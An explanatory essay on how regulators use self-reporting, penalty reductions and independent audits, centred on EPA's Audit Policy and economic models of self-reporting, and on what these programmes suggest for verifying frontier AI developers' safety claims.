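# Independent audits and penalty reductions for self-reporting: what industrial programmes suggest for verifying AI developers' claims

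## Why do regulators rely on self-reporting, and what can an outside audit add?

Self-reporting is when a regulated firm tells a regulator or the public about its own conduct, emissions, accounts or risks. Power stations measure their own emissions, factories sample their own wastewater, and listed companies draw up their own accounts. Regulators work largely from what these firms submit. Because firms have an interest in what their reports show, governments have looked for ways to make the reports more believable, such as lowering penalties for firms that find, disclose and fix their own violations, or having someone outside the firm check its claims. Both ideas now come up in debates about artificial intelligence, where frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, supply much of the evidence about how dangerous those models are.

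### Why regulators take the firm's word

Regulators rely on self-reporting because the firm is usually the first to know about a problem, and sometimes the only one. Its staff run the equipment, keep the records and notice when something breaks, while an inspector sees the plant only on the day of a visit. US environmental law therefore requires many plants to run continuous monitors on their own emissions or to sample their own wastewater under their permits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) that the integrity of federal environmental law "depends upon timely and accurate reporting". The public uses the reports to measure compliance, judge health risks and see whether pollution is falling.

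Regulators also have few inspectors relative to the number of sites and products they would have to inspect. EPA, which dealt with thousands of businesses, concluded that with limited government resources it could not maximize compliance unless firms policed themselves. Other agencies have the same problem. In *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, looked at programmes covering goods from imported food to medical devices. It described agencies that must vouch for a growing number of firms and products without a matching growth in resources.

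ACUS did accept, though, that for some rules a firm's own assessment and report, sometimes called first-party certification, may be adequate. It advised matching the rigour and independence of the checking to the harm that a violation could do.

Self-reporting is difficult to rely on because the party with the best information is also the one that would be harmed by bad news. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recounts cases from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the link. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy that the report puts at 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the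 American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

In both cases, the companies misled the public and policymakers about a hazard, but they did not send doctored measurements to an inspector. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Still, the cases arguably fit AI better than a doctored emissions log would, because AI developers mostly report their own research into risk.

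A regulator that ranks firms by their own reports may single out the candid ones for punishment. When EPA consulted on environmental auditing in the 1980s, one commenter pointed out that a company with an audit programme could look like a poor performer because it reported everything, while another company reported less than the law required. EPA agreed in its *Environmental Auditing Policy Statement* (1986) and said it would make its staff aware of the problem. Some firms also do not know what they ought to report. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI is so new and spreading so fast that developers cannot fully understand its risks on their own, so even complete disclosure would leave gaps.

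### Rewarding disclosure and checking it are different things

Penalty reductions and independent verification solve different problems, though people often confuse them, partly because both are called "auditing". A lower penalty gives the firm a reason to look for violations and admit them. Independent verification makes what the firm says more credible to everyone else.

Suppose a refinery finds a leaking valve and reports it in return for a smaller fine. The discount may explain why the refinery came forward, but the regulator learns nothing about the valves that nobody examined. If an outside auditor tests ten valves and finds them sound, the refinery's claim about those ten is much more credible, but the refinery still has no particular reason to mention problems with valves the auditor didn't test.

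A programme can offer penalty reductions without requiring independent audits, or require the audits without offering the reductions. The best-known American penalty-reduction scheme, EPA's Audit Policy, accepts a firm's internal audit. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the revised text of that policy, defines an environmental audit as a systematic and objective review "by regulated entities", meaning the firms themselves or anyone they hire. None of the nine conditions for full relief on EPA's current page about the policy requires an outside auditor. EPA also promises not to ask routinely for the audit report, reasoning since 1986 that routine requests would lead firms to audit less often and less well. That may be right, but it also means that an audit can help a firm correct its problems while giving outsiders very little to rely on.

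In the programmes that ACUS reviewed, outside bodies test children's products, assess electrical equipment for workplaces, and check that food sold as organic meets the federal standard. A firm that passes gets access to a market or the right to use a label, so these programmes need not offer reduced fines. Audits and penalty reductions can also conflict. EPA generally withholds penalty relief when a legally required audit uncovered the violation, because the firm did not discover it voluntarily.

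ACUS argued that outside assessors can inspect firms more often than officials could, produce more complete and reliable data, supply expertise that an agency lacks, and work in countries where the agency has no staff. Firms may also benefit if one assessment satisfies several regulators or gets a product to market sooner. However, somebody has to pay the assessors, which burdens small businesses most, and the agency must oversee them, for instance by auditing a sample of their assessments each year or buying finished products on the open market to test. ACUS warned that a badly designed programme can add costs and undermine the regulation it is meant to support. These are an advisory body's views rather than measurements of how such programmes performed.

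### Audits, certificates, ratings and inspections

An audit checks a firm's claims or practices against stated criteria, and there are three kinds, depending on who carries it out. In an internal audit, the firm's own staff do. In 1986, EPA thought internal auditors could be effective if they were independent, and it expected large companies to keep their own teams and smaller ones to hire outsiders. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly found in 1995 that effective environmental audit programmes operate free from internal or external pressure and have procedures for checking the quality of their audits. Internal teams can therefore be more or less independent. For example, a team that reports to the plant manager is in a weaker position than one that reports to the board.

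In a customer audit, a buyer checks a supplier or contractor. For example, a manufacturer might visit its waste hauler to check that the waste goes where it should. EPA's guide to setting up an audit programme includes audits of waste contractors and vendors. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the audited firm nor its customer.

Several neighbouring terms cause confusion, and each has a familiar industrial example.

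| Kind of check | Who does it | What comes out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | The firm, a customer or a third party | Findings against stated criteria | A review of a chemical plant's permits and waste records |
| Certification | A third party | A statement that a product, site or management system meets a standard | The organic label on food |
| Rating | A third party | A graded opinion, with no simple pass or fail | A credit rating on a company's bonds |
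| Accreditation | A higher body | Approval of the auditors or certifiers themselves | Approval of a laboratory that tests children's toys |
| Government inspection | Public officials | Evidence that the state can use in enforcement | An official's visit to a factory's wastewater outfall |

Accreditation is the term newcomers most often misread. It means that an accrediting body has found a laboratory competent and well run, not that any particular product, such as a toy, has passed a test. "Inspection" can mislead too, because international standards also recognise private inspection bodies, which firms can hire. ACUS noted that agencies generally cannot or do not hand their legal authority to such bodies. The private assessor does technical work, and the agency relies on the results when it enforces the law. EPA said in 1986 that environmental audits do not "in any way replace regulatory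 agency inspections".

The phrase "third party" means different things in industry and in AI. ACUS applies it to bodies that regulated firms generally contract with and pay. Bommasani and colleagues class contractors who evaluate a developer's models as second parties, and they value third-party evaluation because it is free of commercial and contractual ties to developers. A testing company under contract to an AI developer is therefore a third party in the industrial sense but a second party in theirs. The industrial sense is broader, and calling an auditor a third party in that sense does not show who pays it.

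### Four questions to ask of any check

Since the labels tell so little, it helps to put the same questions to every arrangement:

1. What claim does the checker examine?
2. Against what standard?
3. With what access?
4. Who chooses and pays the checker?

A factory might claim that its wastewater stays within the limits of its permit. This claim is narrow and can be tested against a number in the permit. An internal team can inspect all the factory's equipment and logs, but the factory's managers choose the team's members and pay their salaries. An outside laboratory is more independent, but it may have much less evidence if it receives only bottles that the factory filled. If the laboratory took its own samples on a day it chose, its result would be much more credible, even if the factory still paid for the test.

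Access and independence often trade off, because the people who can see the most tend to depend on the firm. The claim being checked matters just as much, because a pass covers only that claim. A certificate for an environmental management system covers the firm's procedures, and a plant with excellent procedures can still exceed its limits.

ACUS's advice for high-risk programmes addresses many of the same issues. ACUS suggests high standards of competence for accrediting assessors, a required set of rigorous assessment activities, and a duty to give the agency and the public enough information about how each assessment went. Firms would still hire their own assessors, but ACUS suggests that assessors disclose conflicts of interest or that firms change assessor after a fixed number of assessments.

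### What AI developers report about themselves

Frontier AI developers publish several kinds of self-report. A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it does at each level of risk. A system card gives the results of the developer's tests on a particular model and the safeguards it has applied. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgement of the dangers from its models and of how well its protections work. An incident report describes a harm or a near miss. Some of these documents contain awkward admissions. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Its rules then required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it added safeguards to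 Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic was candid, but it was applying its own threshold to its own product. In terms of the four questions, the developer makes the claim, writes the standard and controls the access.

The California Report of June 2025 proposed a "trust but verify" approach to AI developers' claims, in which developers, who know their models best, disclose what they find and others get the means to check it. In a 2024 index that the report cites, major developers scored on average only 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about how they reduce them. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend third-party evaluation, legal protection for the researchers who do it, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms after release. They support outside assessment mainly with a historical counterfactual,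 arguing that independent assessors *could* have given governments better evidence about the climate in time to use it. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that outside evaluation of AI models works. The report endorses no particular bill. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, finds the approach in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, under which companies design and disclose their safety practices and government bodies have power to verify the claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks a robust requirement for third-party verification. The two accounts are compatible, because a state can have the power to check a developer's claims without requiring the developer to hire an outside auditor.

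## How does a firm earn a lower penalty by reporting its own violation?

A US environmental fine usually has two parts. The gravity-based penalty punishes the firm according to how serious the violation was. The economic-benefit penalty takes back what the firm saved by not complying, for instance by delaying an equipment purchase. Under its Audit Policy, EPA waives or cuts the gravity-based penalty for firms that find, disclose and fix their own violations, but it keeps the right to collect the economic benefit.

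EPA issued the policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used it to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In EPA's survey for the revision, 88% of the users who responded said they would use the policy again. These firms had already chosen to disclose, so we can learn little from their answers about why other firms did not.

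### From discovery to correction

To earn a lower penalty from EPA, a firm must disclose a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline. For example, firms must report unpermitted releases of hazardous substances immediately. EPA treats a violation as discovered once any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that it has, or may have, occurred. The test is what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so a manager can't postpone the deadline by failing to draw an obvious conclusion.

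EPA's current guidance on such details is a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) dated January 2021, which replaced documents from 1997, 2007 and 2015. EPA released it on 5 February, according to *U.S. EPA Reaffirms Commitment to Environmental Self-Disclosure Audit Policy with Updated FAQ* (Eagle, 2021). EPA's *Small Business Compliance* web page, updated in January 2026, still refers firms to the FAQ.

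Much of the FAQ deals with timing. An audit can take months, and the 21-day disclosure period runs separately for each violation, often from a date before the audit is finished. If a company finds a violation at one plant and runs the same equipment in the same way at others, EPA (2021) expects it to disclose the likely violations at those plants at the same time. If the plants differ, the company can audit them first. The company only has to say that it may have broken the law, and EPA advises firms in doubt to disclose and let the agency decide.

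After disclosing a violation, the firm must correct it, normally within 60 days of discovering it, and must tell EPA in writing if it needs longer. It must also repair any harm and agree in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence, such as improving its audits. Some violations can't be undone. For example, a firm that shipped hazardous waste without the required paperwork no longer has the waste. EPA may still grant relief if the firm does what it can, even if late, and takes measures to prevent a repeat.

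### The nine conditions

For full relief a firm must meet all nine of EPA's conditions:

1. Systematic discovery: the firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning documented routines for preventing, detecting and correcting violations.
2. Voluntary discovery: the firm did not find it through monitoring, sampling or auditing that a law, permit, order or settlement required.
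3. Prompt disclosure: the firm told EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. Independent discovery and disclosure: the firm came forward before a regulator, a complainant or a whistleblower exposed the violation, and before a regulator was likely to find it.
5. Correction and remediation: the firm fixed the violation, in most cases within 60 days, and dealt with any harm.
6. Prevention of recurrence: the firm agreed to take steps to stop the violation from happening again.
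7. No repeat violations: the same or a closely related violation did not occur at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the firm's facilities in the past five.
8. No excluded violations: the violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. Cooperation: the firm gives EPA the information it needs to decide whether the policy applies.

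The second condition rules out much ordinary self-reporting. A power station whose mandatory emissions monitor records an excess must report it but gets no discount, because it would have found the problem anyway. But the condition applies only to how the firm found the violation, so a firm that finds a problem through a voluntary audit can still get the discount, even if the law then required it to report the problem.

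The fourth condition is meant to stop firms from waiting to report until an inspector is on the way. A firm usually can't get a lower penalty for violations at a facility once officials have begun an inspection or investigation there, although EPA may make an exception if the firm didn't know about a civil investigation and acted in good faith. An investigation at one plant does not automatically disqualify a company's other plants. Otherwise a large company would have little reason to search its other sites after an inspector found a problem at one.

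### What the firm saves and what it still owes

A firm that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery, perhaps because an employee came across the violation by chance, EPA cuts that penalty by 75%.

Suppose a factory has stored hazardous waste for a year without the leak-detection equipment its permit requires, but nothing has leaked. EPA would set the gravity part of the fine at $200,000, and the factory saved $30,000 by not buying the equipment on time. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the policy.

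| What happens | Gravity part | Economic benefit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm discloses and meets all nine conditions | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The firm discloses and lacks only systematic discovery | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| EPA catches the firm, which has not disclosed | $200,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 |

Disclosure saves the factory $200,000 if it has an audit programme and $150,000 if it doesn't. The programme is therefore worth $50,000 on this violation, which the factory can set against the cost of running it. The table leaves out the case where the factory stays silent and nobody finds out, so it pays nothing. Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how likely that is, which the next section works through.

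EPA gives two reasons for keeping the $30,000. Taxpayers who pay late expect to owe interest or a penalty, and the agency thinks the same should apply to firms that delay spending on compliance. The charge also protects competitors who bought their equipment on time.

In practice, EPA rarely collects the economic benefit. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), a law firm's note, reports EPA's statement that it had sought this amount in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures. EPA may waive the amount when it is insignificant, and many disclosures concern late or missing paperwork, which saves a firm very little. I am wary of assuming that EPA would be as lenient with a factory that put off buying equipment. I read the $30,000 as the most the factory would owe if it met every condition.

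A firm that fails any of conditions 2 to 9 loses its claim under the Audit Policy. It may still pay less than the full $230,000, because EPA then applies the penalty rules for the particular statute, which may give some credit for good faith. Under a separate policy for businesses with 100 or fewer employees, EPA can waive the whole gravity penalty even without systematic discovery (EPA, 2021), so a small firm might pay $30,000 where a larger one would pay $80,000.

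Since 2008, EPA has also offered better terms to companies that have just bought a facility. A new owner must disclose violations promptly or sign an audit agreement with EPA within nine months of the purchase. It qualifies only if the violation began under the previous owner and the new owner had no responsibility for compliance at the site before the purchase. EPA can then waive the penalty for the economic benefit that built up before the sale. If someone bought the factory in the example at the end of that year and fixed the problem on time, EPA could waive the whole $30,000 as well. This is sensible because the new owner never had the savings, and without the waiver a buyer might avoid inspecting the facility closely.

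The policy also offers some protection against criminal charges. If a firm meets conditions 2 to 9, acts in good faith and adopts a systematic approach to preventing a repeat, EPA will generally not recommend that prosecutors charge it. This protection doesn't apply if senior managers knew of the violation or chose not to see it, or if the firm had a practice of concealing or condoning violations. EPA can still recommend charges against individuals, and the Department of Justice makes the final decision.

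The last incentive, EPA's promise not to ask routinely for audit reports, has exceptions. If EPA has independent evidence of a violation, it may seek information from the firm. It may also ask for the report if it cannot otherwise tell whether the firm qualifies. In a criminal case, it expects to see at least the part of the report that revealed the violation.

### Who checks the firm's certification

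EPA used to process disclosures by exchanging paper letters with firms. In its 2015 notice launching an online portal, eDisclosure, EPA admitted that it had struggled to resolve the large number of disclosures promptly. Firms must now use the portal for all civil disclosures except those under the new-owner policy, and EPA sorts the submissions into two categories.

Category 1 covers violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires firms to report the hazardous chemicals they hold and release. The firm must certify that it meets all nine conditions, or all the conditions of the small-business policy. The portal then automatically issues a notice that the matter is resolved with no civil penalty, as long as the disclosure is accurate and complete. Category 1 excludes failures to report a chemical release and EPCRA violations that brought the firm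 a significant economic benefit.

All other violations go into Category 2, including those of air, water and waste laws and any EPCRA violation that the firm did not discover systematically. For these, the firm receives only a letter acknowledging its disclosure. If EPA later considers enforcement action, it decides then whether the firm deserves a lower penalty.

The factory with the missing leak detectors would fall into Category 2. It would correct the violation, certify that it had done so and receive its letter. EPA might never contact it again, in which case it would pay nothing. Or EPA might take up the case later and examine whether the factory had met the conditions. The $30,000 and $80,000 in the table are what the factory could expect to pay if it then settled, since the policy doesn't apply at trial.

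In both categories, the firm certifies its own compliance. Within 60 days of disclosing under the Audit Policy, it must identify the specific violations and certify that it has corrected them and met the conditions. EPA spot-checks Category 1 disclosures and screens Category 2 disclosures for signs of crime or imminent danger. Otherwise, it verifies the conditions only when it decides that a case warrants enforcement. If a firm misses a deadline or cannot certify that it meets the conditions, the portal sends it a letter of ineligibility based on what the firm has entered.

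This makes EPA's low rate of refusals hard to interpret. Nearly 28,000 facilities had disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and EPA denied relief fewer than a dozen times because of serious harm or imminent danger. One of those cases involved the evacuation of a community and another the death of an employee. EPA found a disqualifying pattern of violations across a company's sites in less than 1% of cases. Firms may mostly disclose violations that qualify, or EPA may read its exclusions narrowly. Since 2015, some firms may also have wrongly certified that they met the conditions, without anyone checking.

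### What firms disclose

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, EPA received 538 voluntary disclosures or new-owner audit agreements covering 957 facilities, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). All but seven came through the portal. The yearly total has stayed between 527 and 665 over the past decade, but the number of facilities varies far more because one company can disclose for many sites at once. The number of facilities peaked at 1,901 in 2019, fell to 540 in 2024 and rose by 77% in 2025, while the number of disclosures grew by only 2% that year.

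For comparison, in 2025 EPA carried out 8,296 inspections and concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases. So self-disclosure is a substantial source of known violations, but it has not replaced inspections.

The most recent breakdown of violations by statute covers disclosures through the portal from 2016 to 2020, as the 2025 figures don't show which laws the firms had broken. EPA found that 55.3% of the violations in that period fell under EPCRA, and none of the other six statutes accounted for more than 17%. According to Winston & Strawn, typical EPCRA disclosures concern failures to file forms on stored or released chemicals.

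Fire crews rely on such filings to know what is in a burning warehouse, but a missing form is relatively cheap to correct and easy to admit. The policy's design probably tilts disclosures towards these paperwork violations, because the second condition excludes most emissions and wastewater violations found through required monitoring, the eighth excludes the most dangerous cases, and Category 1 provides a quick and certain outcome only for EPCRA violations. The yearly totals are therefore not a count of the serious pollution that firms have admitted. A later section considers whether the policy has improved compliance.

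### Use under the present administration

The second Trump administration has kept the policy and calls its approach to enforcement "compliance first". In its annual report, EPA encourages firms, including new owners, to disclose violations voluntarily as an efficient way to deal with them. In its client advice *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff links "compliance first" to closer coordination with states and narrower demands on firms in settlements. The law firm expects self-disclosure to matter more as a result.

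The value of a discount depends on the full penalty the firm would otherwise expect. EPA recognised this when it revised the policy in 2000. It cited a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey in which more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. If firms expect fewer inspections or smaller fines, they have less reason to come forward. ArentFox Schiff asks why a business should bother with audits when federal officials prefer assistance to enforcement, and gives good governance and the risk of enforcement by states as reasons.

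People disagree about how far federal enforcement has weakened. EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in 2025, the most in nine years, but only 49 were court cases, the fewest in the ten years that the agency reports. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which monitors the agency, complains in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* that EPA now relies almost entirely on administrative cases, even against the worst polluters. In *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*, Bogardus (2026) reports that former officials credit the previous administration for the results. The 2025 fiscal year included more than three months of that administration, so we can't yet tell from the steady number of disclosures how firms have responded to the change of administration.

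Kelley Drye's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, a law firm's guide, recommends the policy to clients but advises them to choose strategically which problems to disclose and which only to correct from now on. This is ordinary legal advice, but it means that even a firm with an excellent audit programme may report only some of its findings to EPA. Correcting a problem without reporting it is still better than leaving it alone.

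### Two programmes in which an outsider looks

Other American programmes give a firm a regulatory benefit only after someone else has checked it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. When an employer with a good safety record applies, OSHA sends a team to review the site's records, tour the workplace and interview workers. OSHA exempts admitted sites from routine inspections, but it still investigates deaths, serious accidents and workers' complaints, and it re-evaluates each site periodically.

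OSHA inspects a site before rewarding it, whereas EPA mostly accepts a firm's certificate and may never check it. The weakness of OSHA's approach is that it depends on continued oversight. GAO reviewed OSHA's programmes in 2009, after the number of participating sites had grown from 1,039 to 2,174 in five years. It examined the files of 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The files contained no record that OSHA's programme staff had reassessed whether those sites should stay in the programmes. GAO also found that OSHA had no adequate way to judge whether the programmes were working.

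The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that about 13% of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or had received citations for safety violations. Most sites appeared to have better records, and a death does not prove that a site's safety system is poor. But a site whose record worsens keeps its exemption until OSHA acts, so a single initial evaluation is not enough.

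The second programme uses private checkers. Under the federal renewable-fuel standard, refiners and importers must use tradable credits to show each year that they have supported a required amount of renewable fuel. Around 2010, some biodiesel companies began selling credits for fuel they had never made. Refiners who bought these credits, apparently in good faith, had to replace them and faced penalties for using them.

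In response, EPA set up a voluntary Quality Assurance Program in 2014. An independent auditor, following an EPA-approved plan, visits the fuel producer and checks its raw materials, production and records before verifying its credits. If a verified credit turns out to be fraudulent, the buyer can raise an affirmative defence. It then escapes civil liability for using the credit if it proves, among other things, that it did not know or have reason to know that the credit was invalid.

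Here the protection covers the buyer but not the producer who committed the fraud. The buyer may still have to replace the bad credit if the producer doesn't. That seems good, because a buyer who could lose money on a fake credit has a reason to care whether the auditor is competent, not just whether it supplies the right certificate. By contrast, the factory in the earlier example would gain nothing under the Audit Policy from hiring a stricter auditor, who might find more violations for it to fix.

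### Should audit reports stay secret?

Audits create a written record of a firm's violations, and many firms worry about who will read it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns clients that opponents in a lawsuit may obtain material from regular audits. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 states passed laws to reduce this risk. Audit-privilege laws keep the audit report out of legal proceedings, while immunity laws protect a firm from penalties for violations that it discloses and corrects.

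Supporters argue that nobody will write a frank audit report if a prosecutor or a neighbour's lawyer can later use it as evidence. They have a point about the limits of EPA's promise. The Audit Policy is guidance that creates no enforceable rights, and EPA says it may depart from the policy in a particular case. EPA's restraint also does not stop private plaintiffs from demanding the report.

EPA firmly opposes both kinds of law. An audit report may explain what caused a violation, how much damage it did and what would prevent another, which is what investigators and injured neighbours most need to know. EPA argues that privilege hides this evidence even in the most serious cases, and that immunity stops states from imposing penalties that fit the violation. It also notes that, as of 2000, federal courts had unanimously refused to recognise a privilege for environmental audits in government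 investigations.

The disagreement is partly about how much less auditing firms would do if others could see their reports. EPA thinks lower penalties are enough incentive, and it could cite the growing use of its policy in the late 1990s. That growth shows that some firms will disclose without a privilege, but not how many others decided against an audit because they had no privilege.

EPA has some leverage over the states because many run federal environmental programmes on its behalf and must keep adequate enforcement powers to do so. Texas, for example, narrowed its 1995 privilege law in 1997 after negotiations with the agency. EPA also reserves the right to bring its own case when a state's law lets a serious violator off.

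Firms can keep some audit information confidential without a special statute. The law firm Kelley Drye advises companies to have lawyers manage their audits, so that attorney-client privilege protects the findings and any pending decisions about what to correct. EPA publishes the terms of the compliance agreements it reaches under the Audit Policy, including the nature of each violation and how the firm will fix it. The public can therefore read about the violations a firm chose to settle, but the full audit may remain confidential.

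## When does it pay a firm to look for violations and report them?

A firm that knows about a violation can report it and pay a small penalty for certain, or stay silent and risk a large one. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, reduce this choice to a short condition. Let F be the full penalty, p the chance that the regulator catches and fines a firm that stays silent, and r the penalty after disclosure. A firm that cares only about its expected costs will report if

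r ≤ pF

The factory in the previous section, which stored hazardous waste without leak detectors, would pay $230,000 if EPA caught it. If it met all nine conditions of the Audit Policy, it would pay $30,000 after disclosing, so disclosing saves it money on average only if p, the chance of being caught, is above about 13% (30,000 divided by 230,000). Without an audit programme it would fail the systematic discovery condition and pay $80,000, so p would have to be above about 35%. If p is 20%, silence costs $46,000 on average, so the factory would disclose only if it had an audit programme. A firm that dislikes risk would disclose at a somewhat lower p, because it would rather pay a known sum than gamble.

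The smallest discount that makes a firm willing to report is F(1 − p), which rises as detection becomes less likely. At a 20% chance of detection, it is $184,000. EPA's two discounts, $200,000 and $150,000, fall on either side of that figure by coincidence, because EPA sets its percentages by how the firm behaved, not by how likely it was to be caught. The same percentage can therefore be too large for a violation an inspector could see from the gate and too small for one that shows up only in a plant's records. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one once they have a lot. EPA does this crudely by refusing the discount when a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.

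### What the regulator saves

Kaplow and Shavell advise setting r equal to pF, or slightly below it. A violation then costs the firm about the same on average whether it reports or not, so firms have as much reason to avoid violations as before. The regulator saves on inspections it no longer needs.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 plants are in violation, and the regulator inspects 20% of plants at $10,000 each. Without self-reporting, it inspects 200 plants and spends $2 million. If all 200 violators report, it inspects 20% of the other 800 and spends $1.6 million. A violator that stayed silent would still face a 20% chance of inspection.

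When violations differ in seriousness, the regulator in the model most often inspects firms that report no violations and least often inspects those that admit the worst ones. This is because a firm with something to hide will be among those that report nothing. The result suggests that a regulator wastes money when it treats a candid firm as a poor performer.

Processing reports costs money too. For each violator, self-reporting saves the regulator pc, where c is the cost of an inspection, but adds (1 − p)d, where d is the cost of collecting a payment. In the example, the saving is $2,000 per violator, and it disappears if collecting a payment costs more than $2,500. EPA's automated portal presumably keeps this cost low for the violations it resolves without human review. The saving also depends on how the regulator finds violations. For example, police posted at a roadside to catch speeding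 drivers would still have to be there if some drivers confessed in advance.

Malik independently developed a model of self-reporting, published in 1993, that allowed for random pollution, inaccurate monitoring, and penalties that are costly to impose. In the literature survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Heyes (2000) reports that Malik found a regulator with self-reporting can audit firms less often but has to punish them more often. Self-reporting therefore looks best where audits are expensive and penalties are cheap to impose. Where penalties lead to long disputes, the regulator may be worse off with self-reporting.

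In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a regulator whose inspectors miss some violations must inspect more firms to keep the same deterrence, so each confession saves it more. But if inspectors also find violations where there are none, every firm punished for failing to report is innocent, because all the guilty firms have confessed. Real programmes never get every guilty firm to confess, but a regulator that relies on heavy penalties for failing to report still needs to be confident in its inspectors.

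In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) analysed another benefit of self-reporting, which applies to pollution. A firm that reports always cleans up, whereas a firm that stays silent does so only if the regulator catches it. If p is 20%, four out of five unreported spills are never cleaned up. Innes also found that stiffer penalties for firms that don't report let the regulator spend less on enforcement. Where damage grows with time, certain clean-up may be worth more to the public than the savings on inspections.

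### Whether to look at all

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm already knows about its violation. Often it doesn't, and finding out takes a lot of work. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at four facilities in Texas. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) cite this figure in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, and they therefore treat looking for violations and fixing them as separate decisions, each of which needs its own incentive.

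Suppose a violation exists with probability q, and that an audit would certainly find it. If the firm doesn't audit, it faces an expected penalty of pF whenever there is a violation. If it audits and discloses, it pays r instead. For a single possible violation, Pfaff and Sanchirico's condition then simplifies, and the audit is worth at most

q(pF − r)

With q = 0.3, p = 0.2, F = $230,000 and r = $30,000, the expected gain from an audit, before its cost, is 0.3 × $16,000, or $4,800. An audit that costs $10,000 would not be worthwhile, even though the firm would willingly report the violation if it found it by chance.

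The formula also conflicts with the advice to set r equal to pF. At that level the audit is worth nothing, because the firm expects to pay the same whether it looks or not. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model a firm can still gain by looking, since it may find a problem that it can fix for less than the expected fine, and a fixed problem brings no fine. This applies to a leak that has not yet done any harm, but not to a factory that has already been out of compliance for a year, so a regulator that wants such a factory to look for violations has to set r below pF.

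An audit can also leave a firm worse off than if it had not looked, because the audit's records, or an employee who knows what it found, may lead a regulator to the violation. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about otherwise.

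Suppose the factory's violation doesn't qualify for any discount and the paper trail from an audit raises the chance of detection from 20% to 30%. If the factory finds the violation and doesn't report it, its expected fine rises from $46,000 to $69,000. Since there is a 30% chance that a violation exists, the audit costs the factory $6,900 on average, not counting the auditor's fee.

Changing the level of a single fine does not solve this. Suppose a violation does $100,000 of harm and would cost $70,000 to fix, and the chance of detection is 30% after an audit and 15% without one. With a fine of $333,333, an audited firm faces an expected penalty of $100,000, so it will spend the $70,000. A firm that hasn't looked faces an expected penalty of only $50,000, so it is better off not knowing, even if the audit is free. Doubling the fine would raise the unaudited firm's expected penalty to $100,000,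 equal to the harm, but an audited firm would then spend up to $200,000 to prevent the same harm.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark remedy is two fines. In the example, a firm that had audited would pay $333,333 and a firm that had not would pay $666,667, so both would expect to pay $100,000. Unlike EPA, the regulator would give the lower fine to any firm that had looked, even if it had neither disclosed nor fixed what it found. But regulators usually can't tell how hard a firm has looked, so the article proposes three substitutes.

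One is to set the fine according to how the regulator found the violation. If inspectors found an incriminating internal document, the firm had probably investigated, so it should pay less. Suppose that 70% of the audited firms that are caught are caught with such a document, against 20% of the others. A fine of $133,333 with a document and $800,000 without one gives both kinds of firm an expected fine of $100,000. (The article prints the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the figures only work if it is one and a third times the harm.) The documents that firms fear would then count in their favour. But a legislature seems unlikely to agree to fine a firm six times as much because inspectors found no incriminating document.

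A regulator can also treat disclosure as a sign that the firm has looked for violations, which is closest to what EPA does. Pfaff and Sanchirico are less enthusiastic about this approach than most writers. Their model assumes that a report is truthful and complete, but a real firm might disclose minor violations in the hope that the regulator will then leave the serious ones alone. A firm that hasn't looked might even invent a moderate violation for the same purpose.

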